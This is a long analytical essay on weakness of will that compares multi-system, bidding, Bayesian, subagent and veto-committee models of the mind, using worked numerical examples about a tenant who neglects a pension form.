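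The model's simulations make this difficulty worse. Daw and colleagues started both systems with equal uncertainty and ran them through the lever-pressing tasks. Deliberation's estimates were more certain early on, because it makes better use of limited experience. With training, habit's estimates became more certain for the lever press, which requires an extra step of search, but not for going to the food tray. When there were two actions and two foods, experience was spread more thinly and deliberation kept its advantage. These results match the rats' behavior. They also imply that deliberation should govern unfamiliar choices, such as what to do with a form that someone has left in a drawer for nine years.

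Arbitration by uncertainty is also meant to be a good rule. Daw and colleagues say that both systems pursue the same rational ends, and they reject the idea that a foolish, impulsive system interferes with a sensible one. If the standard deviations in the table are accurate, the tenant should trust her habits. Even an average of the two systems' estimates, weighted toward the more certain one, gives about 1.5 for the form and 4 for the film. On this model, she goes wrong only if her habit system's estimates are less certain than they appear, for example because the experience behind them no longer applies or never included pensions.

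### Haas's account of akrasia

Haas treats misplaced certainty of this kind as one source of akrasia. On the Brains Blog, she argues that arbitration selects a system for its expected accuracy, not for how highly it values an action, so a person can recognise that one option is better while another system directs her towards something else. In "habitual" weakness of will, an important detail of a familiar situation has changed. The deliberative system detects the change, but the habitual system keeps control because it has long succeeded in similar situations.

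She applies this to an example of Davidson's, in which he is lying in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed and get a good night's sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. On Haas's account, brushing has a high stored value from thousands of earlier evenings, and that value doesn't reflect tonight's circumstances.

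Pavlovian responses can also lead to akrasia. They can hold back an action directly, as in the mushroom experiment, or cause a person to drop options before she has thought through where they lead, which is called pruning. Haas thinks philosophers have disagreed about weakness of will partly because they were describing different interactions between systems and assuming they were all the same thing.

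She deals with Davidson's puzzle in the same way. She replaces his principle, that people want more to do what they judge better, with her own, which ties action to the values of whichever system has control. A person can then, without contradiction, fail to follow a judgement reached by deliberation when habit or reflex has control.

A follower of Davidson could object that this account gives up what made the puzzle interesting. Davidson thought that judging an action better was partly a matter of being moved to do it. If a person can deliberate, reach a verdict and remain unmoved, he might say that the verdict was never a judgement about what to do. Haas can reply that whether verdicts and motives always go together is an empirical question, and that Davidson's principle was a guess about the answer. Her reply is persuasive if the brain is organised as she says.

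*An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (2018) adds that habitual weakness of will should stop on its own. Davidson might get up once or twice, but he would experience the consequences and stop. This seems plausible for lost sleep, but less so for the tenant, because her evenings with a film go well and she never experiences the loss of pension contributions as bad. So the theory allows for a habit that lasts nine years, as long as the damage never reaches the system that would have to learn from it.

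### Is the resulting action intentional?

Akrasia requires an intentional action, but habits can produce unintentional behaviour. Haas's dissertation includes a story by the neuroscientist David Redish, who was driving to his hosts' house on a return visit to Tucson when he turned towards his own old home instead. He didn't notice until he was on his former street. Haas counts this as weakness of will, but Redish was mistaken about where he was going and did not knowingly drive the wrong way.

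Zina Ward makes this objection on the Brains Blog with a nearly identical case. She means to drive to a friend's party but finds herself heading for work. Habit is in control, but she is absent-minded rather than weak-willed, so control by a system other than deliberation isn't enough for akrasia.

Haas's 2018 paper avoids most of this problem by covering only cases in which a person judges at the time that one option is best, believes she is free to take it, and tries to do something else. These conditions exclude Redish's case if he wasn't thinking about the route when he turned. But they don't require the person to act intentionally. Haas writes "tries" instead of "intends" because she thinks neuroscience has challenged the idea that intentions are distinct mental states, though she says her theory could accommodate them.

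A reasonable test of intentional action is whether the person knows what she is doing and could stop if she had cause to. Davidson knows that he is brushing his teeth and would stop if the fire alarm went off. The tenant knows that she is watching a film. An action started by a stored value can pass this test, so there is no general reason why habits cannot be intentional. Among Pavlovian responses, reaching for a cake may pass, but freezing at the sight of a snake doesn't. Haas also argues that a person won't feel compelled by her habits, since the values behind them come from her own experience, which helps to explain why akrasia feels free.

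In the Brains Blog discussion, Chandra Sripada argues that this still leaves out a will that is independent of both judgement and appetite. A weak-willed person, on his view, could have resisted and *decides* not to, which requires such a will. Without it, akrasia looks to him too much like being overrun by desire. Haas accepts that her form of arbitration allocates control mechanically and leaves little room for volition in a rich sense. She suspects that people only experience the process as something they do. In *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, she denies that people can overcome their strongest desire while they have it. Readers who regard that ability as part of acting freely will conclude that what Haas has explained falls short of akrasia.

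### Is deliberation the same as better judgement?

Much of Haas's account depends on her assumption that judgement comes from the deliberative system. She calls this assumption plausible, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

People can reach a judgement without simulating anything. When the tenant tells a friend that it would be better to fill in the form tonight, she may be repeating a conclusion she reached years ago. People also use simulation to pursue things they judge worse. Someone who has resolved to stop drinking may use sophisticated model-based control to get a drink, working out which shops are still open, how long it takes to get there and what to tell his wife.

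Haas encounters the gap when she discusses pruning. If a person has dropped an option from consideration, it is hard to see how he can judge that it would have been better. She replies that he may still be aware of the option, since what he consciously perceives as his options may not match what happens in his decision systems. This answers the objection, but it also means that conscious judgement isn't simply the deliberative system's output.

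The devaluation test raises a further problem, because the ordinary cases that a theory of akrasia most needs to explain may not look much like habits. In Neil Levy's example on the Brains Blog, Nessa thinks she ought to work on a paper she has promised but watches Netflix instead. Levy adds that she would have worked if someone had paid her, or if there had been less worth watching. Making the programmes worse is a devaluation, and Nessa would respond to it before watching any of them. By the standard used for rats, she is acting on a plan. The tenant probably is too, since she picks a film she expects to like.

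Agnes Moors, a psychologist, draws roughly that conclusion about weak-willed behaviour in general. She argues that it usually involves two competing goals, both sensitive to outcomes. A smoker's goal of relieving stress, which one cigarette is likely to do now, may compete with the goal of staying healthy, which skipping one cigarette will hardly affect. Davidson in his bathroom may be protecting his teeth at the expense of his comfort, and so might even be showing strength of will. Haas replies that the disagreement is partly about terms, because habits also serve goals in the sense that rewards shaped them. But she still thinks Davidson's description fits a stored value better than an explicit decision. In principle, a devaluation test could decide the matter. Someone would tell Davidson that the dentist will remove all his teeth in the morning, then see whether he still brushes them.

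Levy's own explanation is different. He doubts that anyone ever acts against a judgement she holds in mind at that moment. He thinks weak-willed people have usually changed their minds, and that they can't reliably tell because they have only indirect access to their own mental states. If he is right, no decision system overrides a judgement, because there is no contrary judgement at the time of action. The tenant's statement to her friend is evidence against him, though it would be better evidence if she made it at the moment she acted.

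### Are there really three systems?

The best evidence for separate systems comes from rats, especially the lesion studies. Haas's 2018 paper notes that studies adapting the devaluation method have also found goal-directed choice in people. Habits have been harder to produce in people. Moors cites five attempts, published by Sanne de Wit and colleagues in 2018, that all failed. She adds that a task used in several earlier studies with positive findings turned out to be unsuitable for detecting habits.

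These failures weaken the inference from rats to people, which supports much of Haas's account, but people may still have habits that the experiments missed. A few laboratory sessions may be a poor substitute for the years of repetition behind a habit like brushing one's teeth, and people who have just heard the instructions may still be thinking about what they are doing. Devaluation tests can also make goal-directed behaviour look like a habit. Someone under stress who keeps eating after she is full could be acting out of habit, or she could be eating to calm down. If a behaviour continues after one outcome loses its value, that shows only that this outcome wasn't driving it.

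The boundaries between the systems are also unsettled. Daw and colleagues treat the systems as strictly separate to keep the model simple, but note that the brain areas involved are closely connected. They also expect the systems to cooperate, with a planner searching a few steps ahead and then using stored values to estimate the rest. Errors in the habit system's stored values would then affect deliberation. The tenant might sincerely simulate filling in the form and still assign it a low value, because the last step of the simulation relies on how past forms went. Moors points to a 2019 review by Kevin Miller and colleagues that classes both model-based and model-free control as goal-directed and treats habits as something else.

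Arbitration is the least certain part. Haas's dissertation calls it an essential "gray box", meaning that her account needs it but its workings remain unclear. She cites a 2014 study by Sang Wan Lee and colleagues that found signs that the human brain allocates control according to how reliable each system's predictions are. The study also linked this process to areas at the front of the brain. These findings support the general idea but not the exact rule, and the worked example above shows how much depends on the rule.

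Haas accepts that the current division may be wrong in its details but thinks it is broadly right. That seems fair for the weaker claim that the brain estimates value by several methods that can disagree. It is less convincing for the claim that people act akratically when the wrong method gets control. If Moors is right about Nessa and the smoker, two processes can both look ahead and respond to consequences, yet favor different actions because they give weight to different outcomes.

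## How competing bids and vetoes settle on one action

A person has only one body, so when two of her internal processes favour conflicting actions, she can't carry out both. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain follows the more certain process, in which case how strongly each process favours its action would not matter. But the brain might instead follow the most urgent process or combine the evidence from all of them, or any one process might be able to block the others. These rules make different predictions about when the tenant will leave her form blank and what would get her to fill it in.

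### Bids for the use of one body

In *The Basal Ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) consider an animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. They propose that each system sends a signal of its urgency, or "salience", to a central switch, which gives control of the muscles to the system with the strongest signal. This report calls that signal a bid. Hunger and the sight of food both raise the bid for feeding. As the animal fills up, the bid falls, and drinking may take over.

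Bids must be comparable even when their aims have nothing in common. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the pattern of firing in a group of neurons could carry the content of a command, while the overall intensity carries its salience. The switch could then compare intensities without any information about food, water or predators.

This arrangement also needs fewer connections. If each of *n* systems had to inhibit every other directly, the brain would need *n*(*n* − 1) connections, whereas a central switch needs only 2*n*. Twenty systems would need 380 connections without the switch and 40 with it.

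Redgrave and colleagues locate the switch in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The output of the basal ganglia normally holds movement back, and in the researchers' model a system gains control when this inhibition lifts from its channel alone. They cite experiments in which drugs lifted the inhibition in rats. The treated rats turned towards anything that touched their whiskers, bit it if they could, and never got used to repeated touches.

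The opposite failure leaves a person inert. Stephan Guyenet, whose book *The Hungry Brain* Scott Alexander discusses in *Guyenet On Motivation*, describes a fifty-seven-year-old former miner who would sit or stand without moving, and would not eat, until someone prompted him. He had abulia, which doctors usually associate with damage to the basal ganglia and connected circuits. Guyenet explains that the basal ganglia seem to become insensitive to bids, so even the most appropriate bid produces no action.

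Two details of the model help explain the tenant's behavior. The model has to amplify faint signs of danger, or a rustle in the grass would never interrupt a meal. It also gives the winning system positive feedback, which stops the animal from switching back and forth between two close competitors. So once the tenant has started the film, a slightly stronger bid for the form would not be enough to interrupt it.

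*The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* (2025) argues that lifting inhibition can't be the key to how the basal ganglia work, because their output rises as well as falls during movement. *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* (2026) adds that an open-or-shut gate is hard to reconcile with the continuous control that skilled movement needs. In the research that *Turning decisions into actions* (2022) reviews, one part of the basal ganglia mostly signals urgency, and candidate actions seem to compete in the motor areas of the cortex.

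These findings cast more doubt on where and how the switching happens than on the idea of a competition. Redgrave and colleagues themselves said that selection probably happens throughout the brain. The bigger gap is between evidence about a rat's whiskers and an explanation of why someone leaves a form in a drawer for nine years. Redgrave and colleagues expect copies of the same circuit to settle choices at higher levels, up to an animal's general course of action, but most of their evidence comes from movement.

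### Alexander's sum of evidence

Alexander, a psychiatrist, later developed his own account in *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* (2021), where he treats the apparent auction as an inference. On his theory, a bid is evidence that some action is the best thing to do now, and the basal ganglia weigh this evidence much as the visual system weighs ambiguous signals to form a perception. The evidence comes from a prior (a starting assumption) in favour of staying still, a reward learner that favours whatever has felt good before, and conscious reasoning.

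The natural way to add up evidence is in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let *H* be the claim that homework is the best thing to do now, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the evidence from the reward learner and from reasoning. If the two are independent once the truth of *H* is given, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\lnot H\mid E_1,E_2)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)}+\log\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \lnot H)}+\log\frac{P(E_2\mid H)}{P(E_2\mid \lnot H)}$$

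Alexander gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. The prior for staying still contributes −2. The reward learner contributes −1.5, because homework has never felt good and computer games have. Reasoning contributes +3, because homework leads to college and a job. The total is −0.5, which gives a probability of about 38% for doing the homework, so the student does nothing. Then the teacher announces that anyone who doesn't hand in the homework tomorrow will fail the class. Reasoning now contributes +4.5, the total rises to +1, or about 73%, and the student does the homework.

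The student's reasons were good all along, and a moderate improvement in them changed his behaviour completely. Alexander thinks the same thing happens with alcoholics who know for years that they should stop but succeed only after they "hit bottom". In his view, alcohol gives them an abnormally strong reward signal that only overwhelming reasons can outweigh.

He also proposes that dopamine represents the strength of the evidence. Stimulants raise dopamine in the frontal cortex, where he places most conscious reasoning. If a stimulant made the student's reasoning count for 20% more, it would contribute 3.6 and he would do his homework without a deadline. Antipsychotics lower dopamine, and at doses that doctors no longer use, patients sat motionless and didn't get up even to eat. Suppose a hungry patient has +4 from instinct and +3 from reasoning in favour of getting up, against a prior of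 −2. If the drug cuts the evidence to a fifth of its strength, the total falls from +5 to −0.6 and he stays in his chair. (This works only if the drug leaves the prior alone, which the theory has to assume.)

The prior for staying still explains the tenant's behaviour less well. Alexander ties it to muscular effort, pointing out that readers will happily wiggle a finger when asked but won't roll on the floor. But the tenant would sit down for either the film or the form, and would need only one hand to fill in the form. In his earlier post, Alexander noted that a walk takes less willpower than a term paper although it burns more energy, and suggested that the prior favours whatever evolution or past reward has made familiar. That fits the tenant better, though a prior learned from past reward largely duplicates the reward learner.

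It is also unclear what the +3 measures. Log-odds of 3 correspond to 95% confidence, but the tenant is surely more confident than that, since she tells her friends without hesitation that filling in the form would be better. If she is 99% sure, her reasoning should contribute 4.6, which would outweigh the −3.5 against it, and she would have filled in the form years ago. So the basal ganglia must receive something weaker than her actual confidence.

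Alexander accepts that the brain does not automatically favour reasoning. His evolutionary explanation is that instinct was once the better guide and that reasoning still leads people astray, as with the many people who had no children because they became monks for false religions. If the brain weights reasoning at 65%, the tenant's 4.6 becomes 3.0, which gives the right behaviour.

But this repair makes the deadline's effect harder to explain. If the same discount applies to the student, his confidence has to rise from 99% to 99.9% for reasoning to contribute 4.5. A deadline seems to work by making it much worse to skip the homework, rather than by making him that much surer that homework is a good idea. A bid therefore has to reflect how much is at stake as well as how likely the action is to be best.

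### Sotala's protectors

Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) begins with how easily people usually correct themselves. Someone who learns that doing her chores in a different order would save time will probably just say "oh" and change the order. Sotala asks why people sometimes see that their behaviour makes no sense and carry on with it. His answer is that "Akrasia is subagent disagreement about what to do."

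Sotala combines the bidding model with ideas from Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy that treats inner conflict as conflict between parts. A default planner looks for the best action and tries to carry it out. Protectors, which exist to prevent outcomes that were once catastrophic, can override it. The strength of a bid depends on how likely the part making it thinks an action is to be good or bad, and on how much importance the mind gives to that part's concern. Protectors' bids get great weight because the mind puts a high value on avoiding the outcomes they guard against.

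His example is Eric, who learns as a child that disagreeing with people is unsafe. He develops a protector that makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. As an adult he says yes to so many things that he has no time for his own needs. Refusing still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. Some of them reach him anyway, so a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed. This gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking the promises he still can't help making, and people eventually stop asking him to do anything important.

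Suppose Eric's planner is 90% confident that he should refuse a request, and its concern has a weight of 1. His protector gives a 30% chance that refusing will lead to disaster, but its concern has a weight of 10. The bid for refusing is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the bid against is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so Eric agrees to the request. He may therefore be unable to refuse even if he correctly judges that refusing would probably be fine.

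Sotala concludes that people can change a behaviour when the mind as a whole finds it probable enough that the new behaviour is better, no heavily weighted part blocks it, and they have enough slack to try it. The tenant is more likely to be held back by doubt that the new behaviour is better than by a protector blocking it. Sotala notes that experience has usually confirmed the benefits of an old behaviour, while those of a new one are often remote or come from a source the person trusts less, as with the film and the pension. He also suggests that vividly imagining an outcome can bring in bids from parts that care about it. If so, a picture of life at seventy without a pension may persuade the tenant more than a leaflet explaining the match.

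Protectors are more useful for explaining why people pay the rent. A protector forms after something terrible happens, and falling behind with the rent can be terrible. Nothing terrible happens on the day a person misses a pension contribution. Both the planner and a protector therefore support paying the rent, while only the planner supports filling in the form. On this model, people will guard against harms they have already suffered, which may not be the largest they face. That fits the householder by the river, who has never seen a flood and has no insurance.

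Alexander is sceptical and asks, "what childhood trauma made my subagents so averse to doing dishes?" Sotala can answer that habits also make bids, so not every failure has to involve a protector. That seems right, but it means protectors explain only some akrasia, and it is unclear how much. Sotala supports the idea of protectors mainly with illustrations and clinical ideas, whereas at least some neuroscience supports the bidding part of his model.

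He also says that people fail to change because they do not know that the change would be a good idea. Some parts favour it and others remain unconvinced, so the system's overall judgement is to carry on as before. If the system's judgement were also the person's own, she would be acting on her own judgement by carrying on, and there would be no akrasia. It is better to distinguish a person's verdict from the balance of bids that moves her. The same distinction applies to Alexander's sum, in which the verdict is only one term.

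### Why an oversensitive alarm can be a good one

It is often reasonable for a part to override the planner because of a small chance of disaster. Suppose the agent loses 100 units of utility if it misses a real danger and 1 unit if it takes precautions, whether or not the danger is real. If a warning sign has a probability *p* of meaning danger, ignoring it loses 100*p* units on average, so precautions are worth taking whenever *p* is above 1%.

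Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, states the general rule. If a response gives complete protection, it should occur whenever

$$p_D>\frac{C_R}{C_D}$$

where $p_D$ is the probability of danger, $C_R$ is the cost of responding and $C_D$ is the cost of failing to respond to a real danger. In his example, running away burns 100 calories and a lion attack costs the equivalent of 10,000, so an animal should run from any noise with at least a 1% chance of being a lion. If every noise were right at that threshold, 99 out of 100 escapes would be unnecessary. Engineers make the same choice. As Johnson and colleagues (2013) point out, smoke alarms go off when people burn toast because an alarm that never did so might miss a real fire.

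Such an alarm needs very little computation. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), Nesse notes that an impala hearing a noise behind a bush doesn't have to calculate probabilities. It needs only a mechanism that responds to how likely danger is, with the threshold in roughly the right place.

The difference between predicting accurately and keeping losses low matters for the claim that each part does well by its own estimates. If a sign means danger 2% of the time, a planner that always predicts "no danger" will be right about 98 times out of 100. But ignoring all hundred signs leads to an average total loss of 200, while taking precautions every time leads to a loss of 100. So it can be better for the alarm to override the planner every time, even though the planner's predictions are nearly always correct.

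The argument depends on counting everything the person loses by responding, including what he gives up. Suppose a man's protector guards against humiliation, and he is invited to a job interview that carries a 5% chance of a humiliation with a harm of 100. The expected harm is 5 and staying at home takes effort worth 1, so an alarm that counts only effort as a loss will keep him there. But the interview is also worth 40 to him. By staying at home he loses 41 to avoid an expected harm of 5, which leaves him 36 worse off. A part whose estimates cover only the harm it guards against will make this mistake repeatedly while performing perfectly by its own measure.

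An alarm can also persist after the conditions that justified it have changed. In Eric's childhood, refusing might have done him 100 units of harm and agreeing might have done 1. Now agreeing loses him an evening, a harm of 20, and the worst that refusing can bring is an awkward moment, a harm of 5. Since agreeing is worse than the harm it would prevent, no probability of that harm could justify it. Sotala thinks people can sometimes reset such a protector by recalling the memories behind it and discovering that the old outcome is no longer catastrophic.

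Nesse's rule applies equally well to opportunities, so it does not by itself explain why people neglect benefits. If missing a pension contribution costs thousands of pounds and filling in a form takes an evening, the form is worth filling in even if it will probably achieve nothing. A well-designed mind would therefore seem to need an opportunity alarm as sensitive as its danger alarm. Perhaps there was less selection pressure for one, since an animal that misses a meal can usually find another but may not survive failing to notice a lion. That is plausible for meals and lions, but it attributes the asymmetry to evolutionary history rather than to the logic of alarms.

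### When every part has a veto

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, developed a model of divided minds by thinking about financial markets. Traders exchange goods only when neither side expects to lose, so either can block a trade. In 2019, Wentworth argued that a class of agents can similarly be viewed as committees whose members must all accept a change before it happens.

These agents have incomplete preferences. Imagine someone who won't swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, and who won't swap anchovy for mushroom either. She isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would swap for a penny. Her behaviour makes sense if one part of her prefers mushroom, another prefers anchovy, and either can refuse. If $u_i$ is the value that part *i* gives to an outcome, she moves from *x* to *y* only if

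$$u_i(y)\ge u_i(x)\quad\text{for every part } i$$

and at least one part gains. Suppose a change is worth +50 to one part, +50 to another and −1 to a third. Adding these up gives +99, but under the unanimity rule she refuses. She would accept a change worth 0, 0 and +1. The rule guarantees that no part is ever worse off by its own measure, and the price is every joint gain that costs any part anything at all.

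Vetoes can keep a person in whichever state she starts in, an effect that is hard to get from bids alone. Suppose a pension is worth 50 to the tenant's planner, and filling in the form has a value of -1 to a part that favours comfort. If she starts outside the plan, the comfort part blocks the form. If her employer enrols her automatically, the planner blocks any attempt to leave. Evidence on automatic enrolment suggests that many people behave in roughly this way, staying with whichever option they start with.

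A strict veto predicts too much inertia, though, since many people do eventually sign up and others opt out. The objection might come and go, so that the tenant finally fills in the form on a Sunday when she isn't tired. Or the veto might be a very heavy bid, whereas a true veto is equivalent to a bid of unlimited weight. In the three-part example, a bid with weight *w* against the change blocks it only if 50 + 50 − *w* is negative, so *w* must exceed 100.

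Raising the reward would help distinguish a heavy bid from a veto. Somebody who changes her behaviour once the benefit is large enough was facing a heavy bid, while somebody who refuses however large it gets was facing a veto. Alexander's alcoholics, who stop drinking when things get bad enough, look like they were facing a heavy bid. Eric might look more like he is facing a veto for a while, though Sotala expects even protectors to relax once the danger has gone.

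Whether Wentworth's committee can be akratic is also debatable. The committee as a whole has no preference between the form and the film, so it has no better judgement to act against. The person is akratic only if her better judgement belongs to one member, or if she herself works out that the gains outweigh the losses and then finds that the rule ignores the total. The second possibility seems closer to the tenant's case.

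### Why the parts don't strike a bargain

If vetoes waste so much, the parts ought to agree to give some of them up. Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth of this, and Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using the example of two friends sharing a pizza. They were partly interested in artificial agents, because someone had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that could be shut down safely.

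| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese** | 0 | 0 |
| **Mushroom** | 1 | 2 |
| **Pepperoni** | 2 | 3 |
| **Anchovy** | 3 | 1 |
| **Sausage** | 4 | 4 |

David and John have a pizza and will get three chances to swap it for a randomly chosen one. Either can veto a swap. John would refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David would refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could both gain if John allowed the first swap and David allowed the second.

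The exchange might still be unfair, because if offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy, David will lose a lot of anchovy pizza and get little in return. So the friends let chance decide whether each promise takes effect, with probabilities that leave the expected amount of anchovy unchanged. The only net effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. If the deal makes mushroom ten percentage points less likely and pepperoni ten points more likely, each friend gains 0.1 on average.

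If each gainer could transfer 1 to the loser, the change worth +50, +50 and −1 would become worth +49, +49 and +1, and no part would object. Where parts can't make such transfers, they could agree on a rule for many decisions at once. Suppose three changes worth +50, +50 and −1 come up, and a different part loses each time. If the parts drop their vetoes, each gains 50 + 50 − 1 = 99 in total, whereas under strict unanimity each gains nothing.

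Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such agents have an incentive to adopt a single, complete set of preferences. If people were made of parts like John and David, they should therefore have bargained their way out of much of their akrasia, so something must be preventing this.

*Why Not Subagents?* lists several things that could prevent a deal between the parts. They might care only about the next outcome, so a promise about later choices would be worth nothing to them. Their beliefs might differ, so that no exchange looks fair to both. Their values might change over time or with new information, or the bargaining might break down.

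Differing beliefs seem to be a serious obstacle for Eric, because his planner and protector disagree about how dangerous it is to refuse. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that parties who disagree could use bets or insurance, but it is hard to say what insurance between two parts of Eric would be. Sotala adds that the planner has no direct access to a protector's goals. It can't offer the right compensation without any information about what the protector is guarding against. Even if the two agreed on compensation, the protector might not receive it, since people who promise themselves rewards for working often break the bargain, as Marvin Minsky observed.

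The subagents may be too simple to bargain. A stored value that rises and falls with recent rewards can push someone towards the sofa, but it can't consider an offer or keep a promise. Subagents sophisticated enough to make contracts would mostly have resolved their conflicts by now, so persistent akrasia is some evidence that they are simple. The same reasoning counts against treating the unanimity rule as a literal negotiation inside the head. If the committee is only a way of describing incomplete preferences, there may be no actual subagents to make a contract.

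But parts may not need to negotiate. Wentworth and Lorell point out that evolution, or a designer, could arrange an agent's preferences in advance. A brain could come with a rule that lets a gain of 100 override an objection worth 1, even if none of its parts could understand the deal. Perhaps brains mostly have such a rule, which would explain why people correct so many of their mistakes as easily as they reorder their chores. Learning could extend the rule to new cases when the benefit of overriding an objection soon becomes clear, but the tenant never gets that feedback from the pension form.

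### Do the parts explain anything?

A traditional objection to theories of the divided mind is that they explain a person's behaviour by putting smaller people inside her, called homunculi, whose behaviour then needs explaining too. P. J. Eby made a similar complaint about Sotala's account. He thinks simple learned responses would produce the same behaviour, so there is no need to assume parts with their own goals.

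Explaining a person's behavior through subagents need not lead to a regress, because a part that only detects a cue and sends a signal of a certain strength is much simpler than a person and can be explained without further subagents. Sotala describes a habit of checking one's phone as a subagent that reacts to boredom, though he admits that this is a drastic simplification.

Eby's complaint is harder to answer, because a subagent as simple as that is just a habit under another name. Eric's behaviour also reduces fairly easily to three responses: he agrees when someone asks, avoids people who might ask, and becomes exhausted when he promises too much. The idea of a protector adds something only if his behaviour changes flexibly to serve the same end. Suppose Eric learns to refuse requests by reading from a script. If agreeing was just a response to being asked, the script should solve the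 problem. But if a protector is working to avoid anger, he should start losing the script, or apologise so profusely that he ends up agreeing anyway. Sotala's account of Eric suggests this kind of flexibility, but Eric is an invented example.

Akrasia may also have no single cause. The definition requires a mismatch between action and judgement, which many things could produce. Sotala's essay alone describes protectors, habits, uncertain benefits and a lack of slack, and Alexander adds differences in dopamine. All of these can accurately be described as disagreement between subagents, but only because almost any failure to act on a judgement involves some conflict between what produced the judgement and what produced the action. That description doesn't help anyone choose a remedy. For a protector, Sotala would go back to the painful memory, while for a phone habit he describes programmes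 that begin with weeks of practice at noticing the cue.

The most damaging objection is that a theorist can choose the weights after seeing what a person does, as with the penalty for thinking in claims of resource rationality. Redgrave and colleagues credited evolution and reinforcement learning with setting the strengths in their model, but otherwise left open how particular channels gain priority. The figures in the homework example have the same problem, because they were chosen to give the right answer.

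A theorist could avoid this by estimating the weights from some of a person's choices and using them to predict others. Suppose the tenant reliably fills in a four-page tax form to avoid a £100 fine, but leaves a four-page pension form blank when it would bring her £2,000. If the two forms are equally tedious, each pound of pension gain counts for less than a twentieth as much in her bids as each pound of fine. Measured loss aversion is much too weak to explain that difference alone, so something else must contribute, probably the tax deadline or the distance of retirement. The theorist must still predict from these weights that the tenant will ignore a £1,000 rebate that requires an equally tedious form and arrives as late as the pension, and that she will act to avoid a £200 fine. The weights would be wrong if she claimed the rebate.

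## How search and learning stop at a loss

A part of the tenant may bid too weakly for the pension form because it underestimates what the form would bring. Two common ways of saving computation make this mistake likely. Someone planning can stop considering a course of action when she reaches a loss in it, and someone learning from experience can stop trying something once it has gone badly. Either way, she won't find a gain that comes after the loss.

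### Planning that ends at a large loss

Nobody can think through every possible sequence of actions, so planners have to prune, or drop some sequences early. They can sometimes prove that a sequence is worse than one already examined, but the proof takes computation and often needs information that people don't have. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people use a cruder rule and stop looking ahead as soon as they come to a large loss.

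Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each box led to two others, and each of the 12 moves had a fixed result: a gain of 140 pence, a gain of 20, a loss of 20 or, for three of the moves, a large loss. The large loss was 70 pence for 15 volunteers, 100 for 16 and 140 for 15. Before playing for money, they practised until they could reach a target box in nine out of ten attempts. They then played 48 rounds, of which the researchers analysed the last 24. Each round started in a random box and lasted two to eight moves, so a volunteer had between 4 and 256 sequences to choose from. Half the time she had to enter her last few moves all at once, which forced her to plan them.

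The size of the large loss determined how much less a volunteer would earn by pruning. At 140 pence there was always an equally good sequence without a large loss, so she could ignore everything after a large loss without earning less. Pruning cost her money at 100 pence, and more at 70.

Suppose she can either lose 70 pence and then gain 140, or lose 20 and then gain 20. The first route leaves her 70 pence better off, while the second leaves her where she started. But if she stops evaluating the first route at the loss of 70, she correctly ranks 0 above −70 and takes the route that earns her nothing.

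In the researchers' model, search stops with some probability after each move, and everything beyond that point counts as zero. The value of making move *a* from box *s* is then

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where *R* is the immediate gain or loss, $s'$ is the next box and *γ* is the probability of stopping. The model has one stopping probability for large losses, $\gamma_S$, and another for all other moves, $\gamma_G$. If $\gamma_S$ is 0.6 and $\gamma_G$ is 0.2, the route through the large loss scores −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 and the other scores −20 + 0.8 × 20 = −4. The volunteer therefore takes the worse route even though her search gets past the large loss 40% of the time. She would take the better one only if $\gamma_S$ were below about 0.53.

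A model that assumed complete search matched 77% of the volunteers' choices. The fit improved when the researchers added a general probability of stopping, and improved again when they let that probability differ after large losses. Both improvements held after the researchers penalised each model for its extra parameters. A model based purely on habit did far worse. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves.

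The best model, which matched 91% of choices, also included an attraction to boxes that had usually led to rewards. Moving from box six to box one lost 20 pence but made it possible to gain 140 afterwards. Volunteers with at least two moves left went to box one 90% of the time. With only one move left, they couldn't reach the 140 and could have gained 20 by going elsewhere, yet they still went to box one about 40% of the time and lost 20. This mistake can't be due to the difficulty of looking ahead, because there were no later moves to consider. It may be the closest thing to akrasia in the experiment, though nobody asked the volunteers which move they thought was better.

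Loss aversion could also make people avoid large losses, even without pruning. If a volunteer treats a loss of 100 like a loss of 240, then losing 100 and gaining 140 feels like −100, as if she had ignored the gain. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models in which gains and losses could carry different weights. The volunteers did weigh the largest losses about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gains. But models with pruning still accounted for the data better, and adding loss aversion to the best model did not improve it.

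### Is pruning a reflex?

Huys and colleagues conclude that this pruning is a Pavlovian reflex, because the volunteers did it just as much when it cost them money. Volunteers facing losses of 140 avoided them much more than the others did, but the model reproduced this difference with the same stopping probabilities for everyone. A loss of 140 makes a route look worse than a loss of 70 does, even if search stops equally often after both.

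With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in pruning. Volunteers in the 70-pence group could also overcome the supposed reflex, accepting the loss to reach the gain that followed when the sequence was short and the loss came first. They tended to avoid the same loss when it came later in a longer sequence. Fixed stopping probabilities can also produce this pattern for the sequences in this experiment, so the pattern doesn't settle the question.

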